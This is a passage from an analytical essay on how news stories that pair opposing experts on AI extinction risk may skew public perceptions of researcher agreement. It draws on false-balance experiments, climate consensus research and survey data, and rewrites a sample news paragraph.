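*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* draws on a panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025, who rated AI scientists on qualities such as credibility, prudence and lack of bias. They rated AI scientists lower than climate scientists or scientists in general. Trust is separate from perceived agreement, though, since a person can think that AI scientists are reckless and also that they all agree.

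For climate change, researchers can compare what scientists believe with what the public thinks they believe. *Closing the “consensus gap” by communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Cook, 2016) calls the difference the "consensus gap" and reports that the public wrongly thinks scientists significantly disagree about whether humans cause global warming. For AI extinction risk, there is data on what experts believe but not on what the public thinks they believe.

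A poll adapting Koehler's question about 20 economists could help show whether the public thinks AI researchers are split into two camps. It could ask people to imagine 20 AI researchers and guess how many put the chance of extinction at 90 percent or more, how many put it below 1 percent, and how many are in between. On AI Impacts' figures, at most about one would be in the first group, between one and five in the second, and nearly all the rest in between. If many people answered ten, ten and none, that would be strong evidence that the public sees two camps. Showing that news stories caused this belief would take a randomised experiment.

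### How far the results carry over

Koehler found that opposing comments affected readers' judgments where experts largely agreed, but had little effect where experts were split. AI researchers disagree widely about extinction, but how widely depends on the question, so the finding suggests that paired quotations may do little harm on some questions and more on others.

| Question about an outcome as bad as extinction | Share of researchers who would say yes, on 2023 answers | Yampolskiy | LeCun |
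|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chance below 90%? | About 95% or more | No | Yes |
| Is the chance at least 1%? | Roughly 75 to 95% | Yes | No |
| Is the chance at least 10%? | 38 to 51% | Yes | No |

Researchers agree on the first question about as strongly as Koehler's economists did on the carbon tax. Most also agree on whether the chance is at least 1 percent. If Koehler's results carry over, a story that pairs the two men should make readers underestimate the agreement on both questions. But one yes and one no represent the field quite well on whether the chance is at least 10 percent.

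Koehler was unsure how far his results would apply to other subjects. He thought that in an unfamiliar field, people might pay more attention to credentials and discount a lone dissenter. They might also be quicker to take any dispute as proof that experts don't agree. The first tendency would not help readers much here, because both men have impressive credentials and neither speaks for a large majority.

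He also avoided topics on which his participants were likely to have strong feelings. Paired quotations could have less effect on people with firm opinions, who may find it easier to dismiss an expert on the other side. But he expected a video of two experts arguing to distort perceptions more than a pair of written comments would. If so, a televised argument between Yampolskiy and LeCun would be a greater concern than a newspaper paragraph that quotes them both.

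The climate experiments apply less easily to AI risk, because their topic has an established answer. When Imundo and Rapp's statement moved people towards the experts' position, it also moved them towards the truth, so Imundo and Rapp could fairly call the change beneficial. A sentence giving the median p(doom) can correct a reader's idea of what researchers think, but nobody knows whether it would also improve the reader's own estimate of the risk.

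An experiment on AI coverage would also have to measure something different from one on climate coverage. A climate story succeeds if readers perceive more agreement among experts, but an AI story could make them perceive too much, as the headlines of January 2024 may have done with "a 5 percent chance". A good AI story would leave readers thinking that researchers disagree widely, that few put the risk near certainty, and that more put it near zero. A single rating of how far experts agree, like the one Koehler used, would miss most of this.

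### One paragraph written two ways

Here is an invented news paragraph in the style that critics complain about:

Experts disagree sharply about whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks it is effectively zero.

The same paragraph could report a median and its spread instead:

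AI researchers disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity, but few are sure that it will. In a 2023 survey, the typical researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5 percent. About half answered between 1 and 20 percent, and about one in 20 answered 70 percent or more.

The second version is only slightly longer, but it makes several changes at once, and the evidence for them varies.

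Koehler's experimental results directly support removing the two opposed comments. They suggest that readers would then get a more accurate impression of where researchers largely agree, though the improvement might be small. They don't show that readers would be much better at estimating how many researchers hold each view.

Adding the survey result also has support, mainly from Imundo and Rapp's work on climate change. An editor who wants to keep the quotations from Yampolskiy and LeCun could put the survey sentence after them, as Imundo and Rapp did with their statement. Koehler's experiments suggest that some distortion might remain, but adding the survey result would probably still be much better than printing the quotations alone.

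The case for reporting the middle half of the answers is less direct. Dieckmann and colleagues showed that people imagine very different distributions behind a range, so it makes sense to tell readers more about the distribution. But neither Koehler nor Imundo and Rapp tested a median with a lopsided spread. Some readers may remember only the median of 5 percent, and others may take "between 1 and 20 percent" as the margin of error on a measurement of the risk. The phrase "the typical researcher put" is meant to prevent the second misreading, but nobody has tested whether it does.

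The opening words, "few are sure that it will", are the weakest part on their own. Koehler cites a study by Kortenkamp and Basten suggesting that a similarly vague remark, that an expert is one of the few who disagree, doesn't fully undo the effect of false balance. An editor who has to cut something would do better to cut those words than the numbers.
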